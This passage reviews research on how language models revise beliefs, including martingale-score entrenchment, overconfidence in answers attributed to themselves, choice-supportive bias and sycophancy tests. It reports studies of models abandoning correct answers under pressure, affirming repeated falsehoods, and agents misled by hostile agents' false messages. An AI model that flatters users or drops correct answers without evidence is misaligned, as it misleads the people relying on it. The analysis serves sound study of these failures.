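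A low estimate of a patient's risk can rise further than it can fall, so Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. After this correction, the response to worsening was still stronger than the response to improvement for moderate and strong evidence, but slightly weaker for subtle evidence. However, the correction would make even an ideal observer seem to prefer good news when the starting risk is low. With a starting risk of 0.20 and a likelihood ratio of 3, an ideal observer would raise the estimate to 0.43 after bad news, which is 29% of the possible increase, and lower it to 0.08 after good news, which is 62% of the possible decrease.

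The model's preference for bad news was largest in the lowest of four bands of prior risk. In that band, worsening contradicts the model's existing estimate, so the model probably wasn't discounting contrary evidence there. This conclusion is rough because nobody knows the likelihood ratios of the edited measurements, and an increase and a decrease of the same size may not be equally strong evidence.

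A model can also be right to change its confidence only slightly, if it has already seen a lot of evidence. One head in two coin tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but the next toss should change the first estimate far more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether models respect this difference. They showed nine open models 64 tosses, either written out or summarized as counts, then added 16 new ones and calculated how much weight the models gave the earlier evidence, measured in tosses. The correct weight was 64. The models' weights ranged from 20 to 53 when the tosses were written out and from 9 to 151 when they were summarized. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the totals, their weights were between 58 and 67.

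A model that counts 64 summarized tosses as 151 will seem to resist contrary evidence, but it would be just as slow to accept supporting evidence. Li and colleagues' measure combines the weights on old and new evidence into one ratio, so it doesn't show whether the model treats supporting and contrary evidence differently.

### Can changes of mind be predictable?

Outside artificial tasks, researchers rarely know the likelihood ratios, so some test a weaker consequence of Bayes' rule. Before seeing the evidence, a reasoner's average expected later belief must equal its present belief. This is called the martingale property, and it follows in one line:

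$$\mathbb{E}[P(h \mid E)] = \sum_e P(e)\,P(h \mid e) = \sum_e P(h, e) = P(h)$$

In the payment example, the log entry appears in 20% of payment faults and 60% of authentication faults. An agent that is 0.90 confident in a payment fault should expect to find the entry with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. Its confidence should fall to 0.75 if it finds the entry and rise to about 0.947 if it doesn't. Its expected confidence after checking is therefore 0.24 × 0.75 + 0.76 × 0.947 = 0.90, the same as before. If the agent expected to become more confident, it should be more confident already. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same property to a model's successive answers, which should not drift systematically in one direction.

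He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measure that needs no correct answers. They regress the change in belief on the starting belief:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

The slope *β₁* is the Martingale Score. A score of 0.10 means that a belief starting at 0.8 rises by 0.06 more, on average, than one starting at 0.2. He et al. call a positive score "belief entrenchment" because beliefs then tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

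They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The averages per reasoning step were 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling models to consider that they might be wrong made little difference overall. In debates about forecasts, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

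He et al. also found that forecasts were less accurate where scores were further from zero, which they take as evidence that entrenchment harms accuracy. They did not establish this link for paper acceptance.

The score changes when an agent discounts evidence. Suppose the agent in the payment example ignores the log entry when it appears but updates correctly when it doesn't. Its expected later confidence is then 0.936. If it also makes the mirror-image mistake when its starting confidence is 0.10, its score is 0.09. However, an agent that ignores all evidence never changes its confidence, so its score is zero, the same as an ideal observer's.

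An agent can also get a positive score while updating correctly. The martingale property concerns the evidence the agent expects, while a researcher sees the evidence that actually turns up. The two match on average only if the agent's starting probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 60% of the claims it gives a probability of 60% are true, and so on. Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to a group of claims of which 80% are true, and 0.4 to a group of which 20% are true. If it then reads conclusive evidence on each claim and updates correctly, its average confidence rises to 0.8 in the first group and falls to 0.2 in the second, for a score of 2. Overconfidence lowers the score instead. If 70% of the claims given 0.9 and 30% of the claims given 0.1 are true, the same correct updating gives a score of −0.5, so overconfidence could conceal real entrenchment.

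Miscalibration is a realistic worry because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not significantly outperform a constant answer of 50% on Igoe and colleagues' overall measure of forecast quality. Miscalibration might also explain the link with accuracy, since poor starting probabilities can produce both a large score and bad forecasts.

Noise in reading the starting belief lowers the score, because a reading that is too high by chance makes the next change look too low. If true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each reading has an independent error of 0.1, an agent that updates perfectly will score −0.20. This noise therefore cannot explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and may have made them smaller. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* corrects for a similar problem in people by using the objectively correct prior to predict the reported one, which is possible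 only when the experimenter knows the correct prior.

Because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, strong entrenchment can produce a negative score. If every belief starts above 0.5 and reasoning drives all of them to 1, the beliefs that started lowest rise the most, and the score is −1. Something similar may have happened in the experiments. One set of instructions required models to argue only for their existing belief, which should produce the highest scores. But on paper acceptance, the only three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning occurred under these instructions. GPT-4o, for example, scored −0.086 with them and 0.073 without them.

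The score may not measure the reasoning model's own beliefs. He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and estimate a probability after every step, and the prompt asked for GPT-4o's own assessment as an independent observer. Two human raters agreed well with GPT-4o, but they were doing the same task, on about 20 problems each. The positive scores are therefore decent evidence that one-sided reasoning persuades a reader, but weaker evidence about what the reasoning model believed. The models also received no new external evidence as they reasoned, so we can infer little from the results about how an agent would treat a tool result that contradicts its conclusion.

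### Large updates that ignore the evidence

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, studied Meta's Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker. They asked the model 1,084 times what it believed about the opponent's hand and compared its answers with two calculated ones, one based only on the cards and the other also on how the opponent had bet.

The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the betting. The model also neglected how common bad hands are, giving them a probability of 17% while the calculation gave 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06.

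The poker model changed its beliefs a great deal, but by amounts that were almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Its updates had a correlation of 0.06 with the correct ones, so the correct update accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the model's updates. Ilanyan and Jain call this "belief inertia", but it is quite different from stubbornness. If a stubborn agent always moved one-tenth as far as it should, its updates would correlate perfectly with the correct ones. Stronger evidence would move it further, and enough evidence would eventually persuade it.

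A regression slope alone would hide this difference. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the model's updates to the spread of the correct ones. If the poker model's updates were three to six times as spread out as the correct ones, its slope would be between 0.18 and 0.36, which looks like ordinary conservatism. A useful report therefore also gives the correlation and the typical size of updates, and calculates all three measures separately for supporting and contrary evidence.

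The same model did better in a simpler game. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B play repeated rounds against an opponent of one of two types. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity. Early in the game, these beliefs changed by about the right amount. In later rounds they changed too little, and the changes correlated less with the correct updates. An agent can thus weigh evidence well at the start of a task and badly near the end, and an average over the whole task would not show the difference.

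### Reading a model's belief

All of these measures need a number for what the model believes. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared three ways of getting one on seven models. For token probabilities, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it assigned to each reply. For stated confidence, they asked for a number between 0 and 1. For repeated sampling, they asked the same question 100 times and counted how often the answers agreed with the model's default answer.

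They then checked whether the models acted on these beliefs. In one test, models bet on forecasting questions after seeing the market's odds. No model bet on the side favoured by its stated belief or token probabilities more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often placed most of their bets on the other side. Lack of betting skill probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's results, because it bet perfectly on a fair coin. The market's odds are also evidence, but a model that moved its belief partway towards them should have bet less on the same side, not switched sides. Some reversals could still be noise if the model's belief was already close to the market's odds.

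In another test, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. A model's confidence predicted only moderately well whether it would search, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure, such as Mistral Small with stated confidence, it was almost useless as a predictor. In a third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and defended answers they were not confident in.

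Token probabilities were the worst calibrated, with an average gap of 0.43 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.13 for stated confidence and 0.12 for sampling. On a scale from −1 to 1, sampling predicted actions best, at 0.61, followed by token probabilities at 0.47 and stated confidence at 0.36. However, Pal and colleagues used sampling only in the user challenge and only with three open models, which makes this ranking less informative. Token probabilities averaged 0.41 for those models in the same test, so sampling did better there, but it was never compared directly with stated confidence.

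Each method can also distort the log-odds regression. Sampling 100 times can't distinguish a confidence of 0.999 from certainty, which has infinite log-odds. Models that state a confidence tend to reuse a few round numbers. Igoe and colleagues counted fewer than 100 distinct values in over 13,000 answers from each such model. Rounding matters a lot near the extremes, since going from 99% to 98% takes as much evidence as going from 67% to 50%. The wording of the question matters too. Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B the rate at which a coin lands heads, then showed it new tosses. These changed the model's probability for the next toss but not its estimate of how many heads to expect in 100 tosses.

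Actions avoid these problems, but they depend on more than belief. An agent may search when it is already sure because searching carries no penalty, or stick with a plan because it failed to work out what its new belief implied. In about 95% of the simpler games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, models would have earned more by choosing the best response to the beliefs decoded from their internal activity. An agent that continues with its plan after reading contrary evidence may therefore have changed its belief but failed to act on it.

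## Do models defend an answer because it is theirs?

When an agent receives contrary evidence, its earlier answer is usually still in its context window. The agent might keep that answer just because the transcript shows the answer as its own. Researchers can test this by removing the answer from the transcript and leaving everything else unchanged.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London ran this test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026.

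### Hiding the first answer

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, for example whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The model was right about three-quarters of the time. A second prompt then repeated the question and showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. It also stated how accurate another language model was on such questions, from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%, and either showed or hid that model's answer, which could agree with Gemma's or contradict it. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could set its answers and accuracy.

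When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, Gemma changed that answer in 85.0% of cases if the answer was hidden from it, but in only 39.2% if the answer was visible. Without any advice, it never changed a visible answer. The table gives the results for opposing advice in four models. The last two columns show the model's change in confidence divided by the change that Bayes' rule required, for the runs with hidden answers.

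| Model | Changed a hidden answer | Changed a visible answer | Update on opposing advice | Update on supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available |

A large gap between hidden and visible answers doesn't show which rate is closer to correct. For that, one needs the ideal observer. Suppose Gemma is 0.80 confident in its answer and a model with 70% accuracy gives the other one. If Gemma is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of disagreeing, and if Gemma is wrong, it had a 70% chance. Gemma's confidence should therefore become

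$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.30}{0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

A model should generally switch to an adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. If the adviser is less accurate than that but still better than chance, the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. An ideal observer that was 75% confident in every answer would switch when the adviser's accuracy was 80%, 90% or 100%, but not at 50%, 60% or 70%, so it would switch half the time. By this rough standard, Gemma changed its visible answers slightly too rarely and its hidden answers far too often.

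The confidence scores are better evidence of a bias. Kumaran and colleagues calculated them from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answer letters, rescaled to match its accuracy on 40,000 other questions. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on average. Without advice, Gemma's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy when the answer was hidden, but was 0.21 too high when the answer was visible. Seeing its first answer gives the model no new information about the city, so an ideal observer's confidence wouldn't change.

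However, it is sensible for a model to repeat a visible answer when nothing has changed. GPT-4o gave a different answer in 35.2% of cases when it had no advice and couldn't see its first answer. Those changes are mostly due to chance variation and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, and a model avoids them when it can see its answer. Some of the difference between hidden and visible answers is therefore just greater consistency.

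### Stubborn and easily swayed

With its answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.10 times as much after supporting advice. It even gave weight to advice with a stated accuracy of 50%, which has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should have changed nothing. After such advice, Gemma was as likely as not to abandon a hidden answer in which it had been 77% confident. This break-even confidence was 92% for advice with 60% accuracy and 96% for advice with 70% accuracy. An ideal observer's break-even confidence would equal the advice's stated accuracy.

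These ratios compare changes in probability, but the asymmetry remains in log-odds, at least in the example above. An update 2.58 times too large would take Gemma from 0.80 to 0.37. This is equivalent to a coefficient of about 2.3 on contrary evidence, compared with about 1.1 on supporting advice, so Gemma would be overweighting contrary evidence rather than discounting it.

The same example shows how a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. When Gemma's answer is hidden, it overreacts to the advice, and its confidence falls to 0.37, so it switches. When the answer is visible, the average boost of 0.21 raises its confidence to about 0.58, so it keeps the answer. That is close to the correct confidence of 0.63 because the two mistakes are in opposite directions, so someone who tested Gemma only with the answer visible might notice neither.

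The two cancel more closely in some models than in others. When the models could see their earlier answer and were given advice against it, Gemma 3 12B was too confident by 0.086 on average and Gemma 3 27B by 0.007. GPT-4o was not confident enough, by 0.25, and gave up most of its answers. These averages combine errors in both directions, so the models may still have held on to some answers much too strongly. But the averages don't show that models in general give contrary advice too little weight, even when they can see their earlier answers.

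Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential, but they doubt that sycophancy fully explains the result. They expect a sycophantic model to overweight agreement as well as disagreement, and these models overweighted only disagreement. It's unclear how far the result extends beyond advice. The models learned that an adviser disagreed with them and how often the adviser was right, which is a different kind of evidence from a log entry that an agent has to interpret itself.

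### Is it the authorship that matters?

A model might keep a visible answer because it copies text from its context window. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking a model which of two numbers was even, a question it always gets right, and showing it the wrong answer presented as its own. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed this answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. Its response therefore still depended on the question, which rules out blind copying, but a model may rely more on the visible answer when it is uncertain about a latitude than when it can easily identify the even number.

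Another possibility is that text in the context window outweighs knowledge stored in the model's parameters. The researchers therefore put 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so both the facts and the earlier answer were in the window. The model changed 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones, about the same difference as before.

The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to another language model of similar size. The model then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a model sticks to a visible answer only if it is the model's own. This is backwards from a Bayesian point of view, since a model's own earlier answer is not independent evidence about the city, while another model's answer could be.

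However, the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt had no such warning about the model's own answer. A model might reasonably ignore an answer of unknown quality, whoever gave it, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. Adding the same warning about the model's own answer would have fixed the problem.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, varied authorship more cleanly. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. The researchers put the same answer in one turn or the other and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice exam questions from the large MMLU collection.

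The models were more confident in an answer when it was in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". All six models showed the effect on all three measures, although Llama 3.1 70B's was under three points on the last two.

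Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers in the assistant's turn were wrong, and many were ones the model would never have picked. The models' existing preferences therefore can't explain the difference, which makes the design stronger than the early free-choice experiments on people. A model apparently gives an answer extra confidence if the transcript attributes it to the model, even if the model didn't choose it.

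A desire to please the user would have produced the opposite result. But ownership isn't the only possible explanation, because a user who offers an answer and then asks how likely it is to be right may sound doubtful. Testing answers attributed to a third party would help separate these explanations. The models also received no contrary evidence, so the experiment shows that they start out too confident in answers attributed to them, but not that they then resist correction. In search tasks, where agents do meet contrary evidence, researchers found no difference between how agents treated their own work and other agents' work.

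### After the choice

A model may also defend a choice by changing its view of the options. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether models misremember the options they chose between. Each of 17 models chose one option from each of five pairs. Each option had ten features, some good ("very comfortable seats") and some bad ("unidentified rattling sound"). In the same conversation, the model then had to say which option each feature belonged to.

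Most models attributed good features more accurately when they belonged to the chosen option. But OpenAI's GPT models also tended to attribute bad features to the chosen option, which makes the choice look worse. They may just have mentioned the chosen option too often. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias, and larger models were generally less biased than smaller ones in the same family. The models had made the choices themselves. The correct answers were still in their context windows, so these errors were failures to consult the text.

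In the second test, which didn't depend on recall, an agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features. The researchers shuffled the features between runs. After choosing, the agent explained each candidate's neutral features, and GPT-4o scored how favourable the explanations were on a scale from −5 to 5. Across 19 models, the chosen candidate's neutral features mostly scored around zero or higher, while the rejected candidate's always averaged below zero. Zhuang and colleagues also found more bias when the wording suggested that the agent controlled the decision.

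Something other than the act of choosing could explain the difference in scores. An agent picks the candidate whose other features seem better, and those features may also make a neutral feature look better. "Works alone", for example, sounds like independence in a good candidate but like a problem in a bad one. The early free-choice experiments had the same weakness, and making the choice at random would remove it. It is also unclear whether the agent was evaluating its own choice. Zhuang and colleagues describe one agent that decides and another that evaluates in their methods, but a single agent that does both in their results. If there were two agents, the evaluator was judging another agent's decision, which is itself some evidence about the candidates.

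A bias in how a model describes its choice would matter more if it also affected what the model does next. People sometimes put more money into a failing project because they started it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this with a business exercise long used in studies of people. The model gave $10 million to one of two divisions of a company, learned how that division had done over the next five years, and then split another $20 million between the two. In other runs, it took over from an executive who had made the first investment.

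After a first investment failed, o4-mini gave the failing division slightly less money if it had made that investment itself ($4.65 million) than if it had inherited it ($5.18 million). The original experiment found the reverse in people. After a success, the figures were $14.41 million and $14.19 million. This is a fair test of ownership because both groups faced the same kind of decision and differed only in who had made the first investment. The test included 2,000 runs, but it used only one model and a well-known exercise that may have been in o4-mini's training data.

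Two further studies by Barkett and colleagues seem to show strong escalation, but neither shows that ownership caused it. In one, pairs of agents discussed the second investment. The researchers report escalation in 99.2% of discussions between equals and 46.2% when one agent had the final say. But the accompanying figures are inconsistent. They list the average share given to the consumer products division as 0.992 and 0.462 in the two groups, but as 0.487 overall. Because the groups had almost the same number of runs, the overall average should be about 0.73.

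In the other study, the prompt cast o4-mini as a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years. He was getting divorced, had a child's college tuition to pay and owned stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the prompt supplied the whole history, so the model had never chosen the division itself and may have been playing the character well. The study also had no comparison group that made the same decision without this history.

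### Changing an answer when the facts change

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests a situation closer to an agent's ordinary work, in which facts arrive one at a time. Its puzzles use default rules, which hold unless there is an exception. For example, a model might read that kitylus normally glow and that Bim is a kitylu, and conclude that Bim glows. It might then read that Bim belongs to a group of kitylus that don't. The names are nonsense words, so the model can't rely on what it already knows. Some puzzles use chains of default rules, while in others the model must decide whether a member of a category inherits a property from the categories above it.

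The researchers asked the model after each new fact whether the conclusion held. For cases where its previous answer was "yes", they compared its accuracy after supporting and contrary facts, and counted higher accuracy after supporting facts as confirmation bias. They found a statistically significant bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and puzzle type. The accuracy gap was 94 percentage points for GPT-5.1 on default rules, where the model answered correctly after only 3.5% of contrary facts.

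The size of the gap is more informative than the count of 17. One of the 17 gaps was less than one percentage point, for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on default rules when it reasoned at length before answering. Without that reasoning, its gap was 67 points. The model's earlier answers were in the conversation in both modes, so this is good evidence that the bias was not a fixed attachment to them. But reasoning does not reliably remove the bias. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and its gap was 67 points on default rules and almost zero on inheritance.

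Sadhu and colleagues tested how models treated their own answers but not anyone else's, so their results can't show that ownership mattered. They may not even show that the earlier answer mattered. After a supporting fact, a model can be right just by saying "yes" again, but after a contrary fact it has to work out how the exception affects a chain of rules. A model that always said "yes" would have a gap of 100 points between the two cases without defending anything. Giving a fresh copy of the model all the same facts at once, with no earlier answers, would help to settle whether the earlier answer mattered. If the copy also wrongly said "yes", the difficulty of the puzzle would explain the error.

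Some models apparently recognized contrary evidence and still didn't change their answer. In 95.4% of cases, GPT-5-mini correctly answered that a contrary fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right answer about the conclusion itself in only 20.3%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. The conclusion no longer held under the puzzles' formal rules, but the two answers don't always contradict each other, because in everyday language a fact can weaken a conclusion without overturning it.

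The order of the two questions also made a large difference. The models normally said whether the conclusion held before they said whether the new fact had weakened it. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on whether the fact had weakened the conclusion fell from 97% to 26%. Gemma 4 26B, which had shown no bias on default rules in the original order, had a gap of 26 points in the reversed order. Whether a model recognizes contrary evidence may therefore depend on what it has just had to write, so it is risky to treat a single answer as a record of what the model accepted.

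### The Putin essays

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim about ownership. They adapted the induced-compliance experiment for GPT-4o, which wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. They told it that it could freely choose which kind to write, but that one would be more useful. They then asked it to rate Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic record and vision, and told it to ignore the essay and give its true view from its broad knowledge.

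GPT-4o rated Putin 2.16 standard deviations higher after writing a favourable essay than after writing a neutral one, and 1.80 lower after writing an unfavourable one. Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are far larger than those in people, but the comparison isn't very meaningful. The standard deviation in a human experiment measures how much people differ from one another, whereas here it measures how much one model's answers vary between runs. If that variation is small, even a modest change in the ratings will be many standard deviations.

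An essay that praises Putin could also affect the ratings just by being in the context window. Lehr and colleagues ran a second study, with 900 runs, to separate this effect from a need for consistency. Half of the prompts offered GPT-4o the same supposed choice as before, and the other half ordered it to write a particular essay. The researchers reasoned that choice should make no difference if only the text in the window mattered.

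Having a choice increased the essay's effect on the ratings. Compared with a neutral essay, a favourable essay raised the ratings by 0.95 standard deviations (calculated across all ratings) when GPT-4o was ordered to write it and by 1.24 when it had a choice. An unfavourable essay lowered them by 0.81 and 1.09 respectively. So about three-quarters of the change occurred without a choice. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it had a choice, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate the essays on quality and on how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for Claude's ratings barely reduced the effect of choice.

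Lehr and colleagues interpret this as a functional analogue of human selfhood, since theories of why people stay consistent usually involve a self. They don't claim that GPT-4o is conscious. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object in a published letter, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, that the context window isn't a rival explanation that an experiment could rule out, because everything in a prompt affects a model through its context window, including the words that offer a choice. Apparently irrelevant details of a prompt can have large and strange effects on a model, and nobody concludes from these that it has a self.

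Cummins and colleagues also ran their own experiment and found that favourable and unfavourable essays moved GPT-4o's ratings of Putin no matter who had written them. The ratings can therefore shift even when the model isn't defending its own words.

In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues denied that their original study had treated GPT-4o as a person and presented new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. They maintain that the model's behaviour mimics human dissonance.

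The critics are right about the larger part of the effect. GPT-4o changed its ratings a great deal even when it was ordered to write the essay, and the critics' finding that other people's essays also change the ratings offers a simple explanation. But that finding doesn't explain why the ratings changed more when GPT-4o was offered a choice, since it wrote the essay itself in both cases. Explaining that difference requires looking at what else the two prompts conveyed.

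GPT-4o may have been making a reasonable inference from the transcript. Someone who reads that a writer agreed to praise Putin when free to refuse will guess that the writer likes Putin more than if the writer had no choice. A model trained to continue text consistently could make the same inference about the assistant in its own transcript. Apparent authorship would then have a real effect, but one that didn't require discomfort or any wish to be consistent. GPT-4o's training data probably also included many descriptions of dissonance experiments, in which people with a choice change their minds more. This would help explain why it showed the textbook result when students in 39 laboratories did not.

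A better experiment would put the same essay in the context window every time and vary separately who it is attributed to and whether the writer had a choice. If choice mattered only for essays attributed to GPT-4o, that would support something like self-consistency. If it mattered equally for a stranger's essay, the model would be responding to what the prompt implies about Putin or about the ratings the researchers expect. A second model could also read each transcript and predict the writer's ratings. If its predictions showed the same effect of choice, an ordinary inference about the writer would be enough to explain GPT-4o's behaviour.

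## What do sycophancy and consistency results show?

Language models often give up correct answers when a user objects. In most tests of this kind the user gives no reason for objecting, so the results don't show what the model would do if the user had a good one. Models could therefore still discount evidence against their conclusions, even though they often give in to objections.

| | The model changes its answer | The model keeps its answer |
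|---|---|---|
| The challenge contains no real evidence | Sycophancy, or some other unjustified change | Correct |
| The challenge contains strong evidence against the answer | Correct | Possible discounting |

"Strong" here means that an ideal observer would change its answer. Weaker evidence should only lower the model's confidence.

Sycophancy tests mostly fall in the top row of the table. Sharma, Tong and colleagues made the subject prominent in 2023 with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The paper showed that assistants can favour agreeing with a user over telling the truth, according to *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026). It also examined the human preference data that developers use in training and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open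 Language Models* (2026). Later tests such as *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) challenge a model over several turns with questions like "Are you sure?"

An objection without a reason can still be evidence. If real users object to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an objection is three times as likely when the answer is wrong, so it is as strong as the log entry in the payment-service example. In a typical test, the experimenter objects whether or not the answer is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1, but nothing in the model's input indicates this.

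### The same flip rate can hide opposite behaviour

The usual score is the flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after a challenge. Suppose two models each face 100 challenges that offer no evidence and 100 that offer conclusive evidence that their answer is wrong.

| | Changed after an empty challenge | Changed after conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 90 |
| Model B | 20 | 25 |

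A sycophancy test gives both models a flip rate of 20%, even though model A usually follows the evidence and model B mostly ignores it. Combining the rows doesn't solve the problem, because a third model that changed 55 answers in each row would have the same overall flip rate as model A, but its changes wouldn't depend on whether the challenge contained evidence. A model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score for resisting sycophancy.

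*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* points out that the flip rate also depends on the model's initial confidence. A challenge with a likelihood ratio of 3 should change a model's answer if its confidence was 0.55 but not if it was 0.95, so two models can give the challenge the same weight and only one will flip.

Training models to resist sycophancy can make them less willing to accept good advice. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and a user then tentatively suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections, compared with 64.8% to 79.6% for models trained with the paper's own method. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since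 a tentative suggestion is weak evidence.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar trade-off in four small open models. It compared their responses to a user's bare suggestion, a reference note, and the note's content presented as the user's own claim. Methods that made models yield less to bare suggestions often made them less likely to correct a wrong answer when given evidence.

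*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) measured how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. Models that followed the user more often also tended to follow the reliable source more often. A model can therefore do well on a sycophancy test because it rarely changes its position for anyone. To judge which models were closest to correct, we would need to know how much weight the source's endorsement deserved.

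The trade-off may be smaller when models have room to finish reasoning. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when replies are too short for this, giving in and self-correction behave like one general tendency to change answers. With longer replies, they become distinct tendencies, and self-correction has the larger effect. Even an empty challenge can then improve accuracy overall. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time, and after a challenge corrects half of its wrong answers but abandons a tenth of its right ones, its accuracy rises to 82%.

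### Repeating a false claim

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested how seven models respond to repeated false claims (*Scientific Reports*, 2026). They gave each model 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", 50 times each and kept the whole conversation in context, according to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the false claim on 0.08% of turns, and GPT-3.5 on 12.3%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but affirmed 18 of them at the fiftieth repetition.

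All of these results belong in the top row of the table. The user has offered no new evidence by the fiftieth repetition, so Claude was right to hold firm. But a program that ignored all user input would have scored even better, so the low rate is not evidence that Claude would respond well to a good argument. The models are also old by now. All seven gave way more often on obscure topics, according to University of Arizona News' *Study*, roughly as one would expect if they knew less about those topics and so had weaker grounds for holding firm.

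A second experiment, in which the user argued with increasing force, is harder to interpret. ScholarPeer reports that DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods on 22.2% of turns, but the model's replies were often sarcastic, and the labellers disagreed about what the sarcasm meant.

Some tests use invented evidence, which doesn't fit neatly in either row. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate. The researchers disagreed with the model, then claimed to be experts, then cited made-up evidence. An experimenter knows that a made-up study is worthless, but a model that can't look it up may be right to become less confident. A fair test has to classify evidence by what the model could have known about it. This may not matter much here, since most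 of the changes came at the first objection, before the researchers cited any evidence.

Repetition can also make an agent seem stubborn. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), agents scheduled meetings through shared message boards, where hostile agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had accepted the claim, the agent gave a false answer 58% of the time when asked again with the full conversation in view. Removing the most influential message lowered this only to 50%, while removing all the messages that the researchers' method picked out lowered it to 2%.

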